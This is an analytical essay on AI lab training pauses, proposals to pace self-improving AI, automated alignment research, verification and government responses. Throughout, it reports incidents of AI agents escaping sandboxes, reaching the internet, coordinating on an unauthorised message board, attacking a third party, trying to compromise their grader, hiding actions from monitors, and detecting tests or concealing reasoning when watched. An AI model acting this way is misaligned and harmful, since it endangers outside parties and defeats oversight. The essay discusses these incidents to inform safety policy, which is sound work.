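OpenAI paused frontier model training in September because a research model had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI then set teams of agents to attack its research systems, and the agents escaped their restricted environments, moved between machines and reached the live internet (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). OpenAI fixed the flaws the agents had used and resumed training on October 1. By November it had barred live internet access during frontier model training and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use or from internal use to release (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

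Eleven days is enough time to patch software and tighten network security, but not to build secure data centres or find better ways of making models trustworthy. A company can therefore make quick repairs after an incident, but has to start slower work based on a forecast. Even the quick repairs need outside checking. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found an exploit that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

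The causes of Anthropic's summer pauses are less clear. In July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured evaluations. A month later, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described the halt to external cybersecurity evaluations and the pause in some training. The timing suggests that Anthropic was reacting to the break-ins.

Anthropic's November delay is the clearest example of a company acting on a forecast. Amodei wrote that AI can't yet build its successors without people but could "in the near future", and that Anthropic had put off its next model before anything went wrong. The company has also postponed full internal use of one frontier model and paused general release of new ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It has used the time to find and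 fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Dozens of technical staff had already moved to alignment, security and monitoring, and Mathur reports that more than 100 others, including senior team leaders, are following.

Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the training start in January. It also found that the prospectus Anthropic filed in October, before selling shares to the public, listed a postponement of "more than a month" among the risks to investors. False statements in a prospectus can bring legal penalties, so the filing is better evidence than Amodei's essay that the delay was real. The filing also means that Anthropic had decided on the delay at least five weeks before Amodei presented it as a step towards pacing.

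How much Anthropic lost is harder to judge. Amodei calls six weeks substantial because leading American companies are often only a few months apart and Chinese ones are generally 6 to 12 months behind. If time horizons double every four months, six weeks is about a third of a doubling. But Anthropic kept selling new models, releasing two on November 9. It arguably lost more by holding back Mythos from February to June, as Amodei says it did. OpenAI says its own pause also hurt it competitively, and that it decided to pause without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards.

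### A two-week wait

Amodei also announced an experiment. When Anthropic finishes training a frontier-advancing model, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make later ones more capable. He wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, and says Anthropic may lengthen its own over time.

The mathematician Olle Häggström finds the offer almost absurdly small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that a self-improving AI needs six more generations to reach a dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days add up to less than three months, while six waits of 90 days would add up to about 18 months, enough for the safeguard in the earlier example. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because Anthropic could continue its research with the previous model during each wait.

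The rule would matter more if self-improvement became very fast. Ord showed that capability can't approach infinity at a finite date if each round of self-improvement takes some minimum time. A 14-day wait sets such a minimum, as long as each generation depends on the one before, and limits a company to 26 generations a year. Laboratories now take months over each generation, so the wait would hardly affect today's pace, but it would prevent the most extreme kind of intelligence explosion.

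Anthropic also decides which research counts as improving capabilities. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt, but the boundary isn't always clear. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful. Still, the exemption gives safety researchers two weeks alone with each new model.

### Handing alignment research to AI

That head start helps with the laboratories' most ambitious plan based on their forecasts, which is to have AI do much of the research on making AI safe. If the work would take people decades and powerful AI is only a few years away, people can't finish in time alone. Clark notes that Anthropic is publishing work on automated alignment researchers. He calls Google DeepMind more cautious, but it also says that "automation of alignment research should be done when feasible".

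The plan works only if AI becomes good enough to help with alignment before it becomes too capable for people to check, and if the research produces results while they can still change how companies train their models. Faster research doesn't guarantee this. Suppose alignment needs ten more years of work at the human pace, and a model too capable to supervise needs four. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times faster, alignment takes one year and the dangerous model less than five months, so alignment still takes two and a half times as long and comes too late.

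For alignment to finish first in this example, AI would have to speed up alignment research at least 2.5 times as much as it speeds up other research. A company can influence this ratio by giving safety research more of its staff and computing power, or by slowing its other research. Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 people adds staff to safety research, and its waiting period slows other research a little. A company that spent most of its AI researchers' time on building stronger models would be working against its own plan.

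AI may also be naturally better at research that makes models more capable than at alignment research. It improves fastest where a program can score the result, and much of the work on capabilities is easy to score. The Claude agents that beat two human researchers on an alignment problem in April 2026 had such a score to aim for, and their method didn't transfer cleanly to production models. Clark still expects fast improvement, because weak early results on the other tests he surveys became strong within about a year.

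The plan is already producing results in security work, which is easier to check. When OpenAI's agents attacked its containment systems, engineers could tell whether they had reached the internet and could patch whatever flaws they had found. The agents also discovered a flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool that much of the web uses. Stronger models should be better attackers in such tests, so this part of safety research may keep up with capability for some time.

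It is much harder to check whether a model has good aims. Clark lists several reasons why today's methods might fail on models that build their successors. A badly designed training task can reward cheating and so teach the model to cheat. A model can also hide its real aims during tests. Once AI contributes the main ideas about how to train AI, people may no longer understand the methods well enough to notice a mistake.

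A laboratory that plans to use AI to research whether models are trustworthy faces a particular problem, because the AI doing the research would be the kind of system under investigation. If people can't tell whether a model is trustworthy, they can't fully trust its research on that question. They could have several models check one another, but models trained in similar ways may share the same faults. They could also use a weaker model that they understand better, but the research would be slower. The most reliable safeguard is for people to reproduce the important results themselves, which takes time that a company in a close race may not have.

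## What governments and the public are asked to prepare

In 2026, leaders and staff of the laboratories began asking for laws that could give every American laboratory more time for safety work without putting any of them behind the others. They also began asking for help for people who lose work to AI. Some of these measures make sense only if the fast forecasts are right, while others would be worth having even if progress stalled.

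Suppose a measure costs C and prevents harm worth F if AI advances quickly, or S if it advances slowly. If p is the chance of quick progress, the measure is worth its cost when

pF + (1 − p)S > C

A measure that costs $1 billion and would save $5 billion under quick progress but nothing under slow progress is worth funding only if the chance of quick progress is above 20%. If it would also save $800 million under slow progress, a 5% chance is enough. A government that distrusts the laboratories' dates can therefore still justify a lot of preparation.

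Some measures can also take effect only once there is evidence, such as a failed safety test or a rise in unemployment, but the law has to be in place beforehand. If Congress took two years to respond to the evidence and time horizons doubled every four months, they would grow 64-fold before it acted.

| When the measure is worth having | Examples |
|---|---|
| At any speed of progress | Statistics on AI and jobs, protection of models against theft, limits on government purchases of personal data |
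| When set evidence appears | Blocking a model that fails a safety test, wage insurance, long-term income support |
| Only if progress is fast | A compulsory wait before a new model helps build the next one, international limits on the pace of AI |

### Jobs, income and institutions

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei asks governments to track job losses from AI more closely, because governments have data that companies lack. He also proposes wage insurance, which pays people the difference when they have to take a lower-paid job. Someone who goes from $90,000 a year to $65,000 would receive $25,000. If AI displaces few people, few will claim, so a government doesn't need to know how many jobs will disappear before it sets up the scheme. His proposed tax incentives for companies that avoid layoffs are harder to target, because a company could collect them for keeping staff it never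 meant to dismiss.

If AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, Amodei thinks a large part of the workforce will need long-term income support. He suggests a universal basic income, paid for by taxes on the relevant companies or a higher capital gains tax. This would be very expensive to introduce based only on a forecast, but Congress could pass a law now that starts payments if, for example, labour's share of income falls by a set amount.

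Amodei also mentions universal capital accounts, which would give everyone a share of the income from capital. In the extreme scenario by Korinek and colleagues, capital receives about 55% of income, and compensating cognitive workers would take about 9% of GDP. Accounts that paid only those workers would therefore need about a sixth of all capital income, and universal accounts would need more. A government would have to start early to build holdings that large. If the boom never came, people would still own the assets, so the case for the accounts depends less on forecasts of fast progress being right than the case for a basic income does.

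The essay also proposes changes to institutions that AI could overwhelm. Drugs typically take seven or eight years to get through American or European regulation, and Amodei wants regulators to decide now what evidence they would need to accept AI simulations in place of some experiments. He would ban fully autonomous weapons from domestic use and give anyone facing government action access to AI as capable as the government's. He would also stop the government buying personal data in bulk for surveillance, a reform that doesn't rely on any forecast because the purchases already happen.

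William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make a broader case for early preparation in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They think AI could bring a century of technological progress within a few years, along with new weapons, AI-backed dictatorships and disputes over resources in space. They argue that people can't always wait for advanced AI to help solve these problems, because some decisions will be hard to reverse. Rival countries, for example, may be more willing to agree to share power while none of them knows which will end up strongest. The argument is stronger for agreements of this kind that require little up front than for detailed rules about technologies that nobody has built.

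### Testing models like aircraft

Amodei avoided proposing detailed rules in 2023 and 2024 because he thought they would probably miss the real risks. He says Anthropic has had the same problem with its own policies, where requirements that matter very little can take up 95% of the compliance effort. Anthropic supported transparency laws instead. By June 2026, he thought the risks were clear enough to regulate AI the way aircraft are regulated.

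Under his June proposal, a qualified third party would test every model above a certain amount of computation for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas. The tester could be a public agency or a private organisation that the government licenses and inspects.

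The forecasts are only part of the case for testing AI models. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous whether it took two years to develop or ten, so the need for testing depends on what models can do. Fast progress makes it more urgent to have testers ready.

In June Amodei also wrote that AI might, perhaps soon, resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, but that policy shouldn't go further than the evidence supports. Three months later he asked the whole industry to slow down.

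### The staff letter

Employees of the laboratories had asked for something similar in July, in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They want the American government to support international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*. akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list from July 28, shows 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The number later passed 1,300, with signatories from every American frontier company.

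Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, find three claims in the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be seriously risky, and that an option to slow down is a good way to deal with the risk. The signatories ask only for the means to slow down, so someone who doubts the first claim could still sign. Developing those means would cost little, and if the fast forecasts proved right, there would be no time to do it later.

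### Amodei's three premises

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, Amodei argues that companies must slow down now. His first premise is that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it helps build its successors.

The evidence for this has grown since he wrote. In METR's November estimate, AI accounted for most of the acceleration at Anthropic. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic says it has met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, and that Google DeepMind attributed a leap in its Gemini models to self-improvement. But if the economists who attribute the acceleration to higher spending are right, restricting AI's role in research would slow progress less than Amodei hopes.

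His second premise is that misaligned agents can act together, as they did in July when OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, outlines the incident. About 1,200 agents, nearly all running the same unreleased research model, escaped their restricted environments. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board. Hundreds attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company outside the test, and they tried to compromise the program that was grading them.

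Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027), an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He asks every company to act as if the incident had happened to it, because similar but milder incidents have occurred, including at Anthropic.

The incident is good evidence that copies of a model can coordinate on something their developers didn't want. It is weaker evidence that AI progress should be slower, since better isolation might have prevented it, and OpenAI could improve its isolation without delaying a model. Amodei's conclusion also depends on the claim that the agents' abilities will grow faster than companies can learn to contain them. OpenAI had trouble with containment in September, after it had tightened its security, which gives that claim some support.

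The third premise is that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability would greatly reduce the risk. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compares studying those models for alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine" of information about what can go wrong. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists his four uses for the extra time: running laboratories more carefully, aligning models, understanding what happens inside them, and testing them better.

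Critics could use Amodei's bacteria comparison to argue against him. If studying the models of 2023 taught researchers little about those of 2026, studying today's models may teach them little about those of 2028. Amodei's best answer is that current models already cheat, hack and recognise tests, so researchers can study the behaviour they fear. A year of study is therefore much more useful now than it was in 2023, but it may not be enough.

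### Three steps and five principles

The September essay proposes three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same continuing access as employees. The evaluators would check the company's safety practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, especially China. Amodei says the steps need not happen strictly in that order.

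In November, Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, summarises its five principles in some detail:

1. Companies assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release. They disclose serious incidents publicly and share sensitive material with evaluators or regulators.
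2. Government agencies or licensed organisations test the models. The government can block training and internal use as well as release.
3. Every frontier company takes in embedded evaluators, who may be government staff or work for licensed private organisations.
4. Companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.
5. An agency sets levels of capability and the safety requirements that go with them. It can block a model that reaches a level without meeting the requirements, even if the model poses no imminent danger.

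The first three principles would be useful however fast AI advances, because the Hugging Face incident happened inside a company, before anyone had released the research model. A law that covered only released models would not have applied to it. The waiting period makes sense only if AI is speeding up AI research. The fifth principle depends on evidence about each model, so it would slow companies only when capabilities advanced faster than safety.

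### What a waiting period would do

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Its effect is easy to estimate. Suppose a new model lets a company do research g times as fast as the previous model did, and the company has to wait w days before using it for that. During the wait, it carries on with the previous model. If the wait ends before the next model is finished, that model arrives later by

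w × (1 − 1/g)

days. With a 90-day wait, the delay is 21 days if the new model makes research 1.3 times as fast, 45 days if it makes it twice as fast, and 81 days if it makes it ten times as fast. The rule is therefore mild while self-improvement is weak and bites as it gets stronger, which makes it a sensible precaution for someone unsure how strong the feedback will be.

Delaying each generation of models by 21 or 45 days would not provide the extra year or two that Amodei wants. A year's delay would take about 18 generations at 21 days each, or eight at 45 days. Most of the extra time would have to come from blocking models that lack adequate safeguards. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, makes a similar criticism in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, saying that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically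 from where it is today.

### Checking that a company has slowed down

The pause Anthropic described in June would have to cover "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries", as quoted in Fortune, and each lab would need a way to check that the others had stopped. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, calls this an extremely complex form of arms control.

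Arms control has worked best where countries could see what they had banned. In The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, the policy analyst Aditya Sinha points out that the 1963 test ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests because other countries couldn't detect them from a distance. Later agreements limited missiles, which satellites could count. But from outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks like one where it is answering customers' questions. Even a record of what the chips were doing could be ambiguous, because much of reinforcement learning consists of a model generating answers, just as it does for customers.

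Governments could limit the computation in each training run instead, but such a limit weakens as algorithms improve. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms each year triple what a unit of computation can achieve. At that rate, a company could get nine times as much out of the same permitted run after two years. Amodei prefers capability thresholds because he thinks limits on computation are easier to get around than tests of what a model does.

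Thresholds depend on reliable tests, and models are making these harder to run. Rodriguez writes in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI's Astra could tell it was being tested around half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. A model that recognises a test could hide an ability as well as a bad motive. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert objects more generally that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers pacing to a pause. A regulator could avoid some of these problems by testing for specific dangerous abilities, such as finding exploitable flaws in software, rather than for general ability.

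Embedded evaluators are the most practical answer within one country, because they can see training plans and talk to staff. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit them, but Zvi reports that neither company lets evaluators see everything an employee would, partly to protect commercial secrets. Amodei cites bank supervision as a precedent. Sinha notes, however, that bank examiners work for the supervisor, whereas the AI companies invite their own evaluators and keep a narrow power to redact their findings. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That contract gives Accenture a reason to be lenient. Part 2 would allow government staff to do the work, which would remove this conflict of interest if Congress funded enough of them.

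None of this works for China, which is unlikely to let American evaluators into its laboratories. Amodei proposes four levels of international agreement, starting with a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The next three are safety assessments before release, limits on self-improvement, and limits on the overall pace. The upper levels need verification methods that don't yet exist. The lower ones are more realistic, because a country gains little by secretly helping terrorists make a plague that could spread to its own people.

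### Whether rivals would gain

If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, their lead over Chinese companies might hardly change, although the usual objection to slowing down is that China would catch up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models. They can train on the answers of American models, copy published methods and buy training data more cheaply once it is no longer new. If American models came out six months later, Chinese companies would also get this help six months later.

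The leading American companies should also be able to give up half their computing power and stay ahead of Chinese ones. They have about 16 times as much, which should be worth a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling is worth a little over three months. Giving up half would therefore reduce the lead to just under ten months. Chinese companies are thought to recover 6.5 months by training on American models, which would leave a lead of about three months. If American companies gave up three quarters of their computing power, they would have no lead left.

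So the United States can probably slow down on its own, but only by a limited amount. The 6.5-month figure is uncertain, and the ChinaTalk writer suspects that Chinese companies gain more than that from American work in total.

Amodei would protect the United States' lead with tighter controls on chips and action against the theft and copying of AI models. Sinha sees a conflict between asking the United States to slow down and asking it to widen its lead. He cites a model of a two-player race in which the leader pauses and the follower sprints until its fear of a catastrophe grows, rather than until it runs short of chips. Amodei's essay has three paragraphs about chips and one sentence about sharing incident data with Beijing. Chip controls could still be worthwhile because they give the leader room to slow down regardless of what the follower believes, but they do nothing to persuade the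 follower to stop.

American companies also worry about one another. Rodriguez notes that OpenAI's rules allow it to relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. The companies could agree to slow down together, but that might be illegal. American courts treat a bare agreement between competitors to restrict output as unlawful whatever its purpose, and Holland & Knight warn that courts might treat an agreement to slow down the same way. An agreement to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable would be legally safer, but it wouldn't slow anyone down. A law that imposed the same wait on every company would avoid the legal problem, because the companies would be following the law rather than agreeing among themselves.

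### Who should set the pace

Many critics object to AI companies having any say in how fast AI should advance. Established companies often benefit from regulation that newcomers can't afford to meet. Sinha argues that a system of checkpoints would lock in the ranking of companies at the time it began, and The American Conservative calls the result a cartel. Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which protects small firms but not one that is about to catch up. The critics' suspicion is a good reason to have someone other than Anthropic write the thresholds, though it isn't evidence about whether the rules would make AI safer.

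Amodei says nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who likes many of the November proposals, thinks Anthropic's lobbying contradicts them. According to Common Dreams, he says the only federal bill the company has promoted was an industry draft in October. It would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only in cases of imminent catastrophic harm. In Part 2, Amodei takes the opposite position on both points and wants states to be free to go further in most areas. Bullock suggests testing Anthropic's position by writing the bill the essay describes and seeing whether the company supports it.

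Others think the proposals are too weak. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill that would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive rules. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can yet reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so case-by-case approval could let companies carry on as before "with a stamp of approval". This is a serious problem for the fifth principle. An agency could block any model whose safety it can't establish, but with today's methods that might amount to the pause Amodei rejects.

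Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build AI first, because AI has great benefits, and because he believes companies can build it safely. Zvi points out that the first reason would not apply if every country took part, and asks whether Amodei would support a pause on those terms. Amodei's answer would show how much of the disagreement is about China and how much is about whether AI can be made safe.

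David Sacks, a prominent critic of the plan, replies that the leading companies can slow down whenever they like and that liability already gives them a reason to be careful. Sinha answers that the agents in July attacked a third party, so customers choosing safer products would not have prevented the attack. Victims can sue afterwards, but no company could pay for a catastrophe that cost more than the company was worth. Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation, which seems right for harms of that size.

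### Preparing instead of slowing down

Some people, including Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread over decades, would rather make society more resilient than slow AI progress. Governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and help hospitals fix their software. These measures also help against human attackers, so they are worth having however AI develops. Fist and Khan think enough preparation might even make it possible to manage the risks of automated research while AI advances faster than it does today. They still want the government to develop ways to slow AI progress in case preparation falls short.

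Preparing defenses takes time. Claude Mythos Preview found serious software flaws faster than people could fix them, and a new vaccine has to reach millions of people before it protects a country. If attackers get a new ability every few months and defenders need a year to respond, they will fall behind if they rely on resilience alone. Holding back a dangerous ability while defenders prepare combines restriction with resilience. Resilience also helps less against a model that people depend on, because they may be unwilling to switch it off.

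### How governments have responded

President Trump called fears about AI a "hoax" within days of the September essay and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". China's foreign ministry said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Amodei's emphasis on chip controls made that reaction likely.

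Both governments have nevertheless done some of the less demanding things on Amodei's list. On September 29, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the accord provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Amodei says it supports steps similar to his embedded evaluators. But the accord is voluntary, so companies can legally ignore it.

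The American government also has a framework for reviewing advanced models, and those reviews are voluntary too. Trump ordered the framework in June, and officials finished it by August 1, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but would not publish it. Outsiders therefore can't tell what a model has to do to pass, or whether a company has followed the framework.

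Binding rules have come mainly from the states. California, New York and Illinois have passed transparency laws, with Anthropic's support, that require companies to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. These requirements are useful however fast AI progresses, but the laws don't include the waiting period or the federal power to block training that Amodei now wants. His five principles are still an outline, although public opinion may help them. Rodriguez says that two thirds of Americans, across the political spectrum, think AI is moving too fast.

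The United States and China have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Both governments could find it useful without accepting the laboratories' forecast dates, because AI agents that escape human control in one country could attack computers in the other. The agreement does not cover the pace of AI development or require either country to allow inspections.
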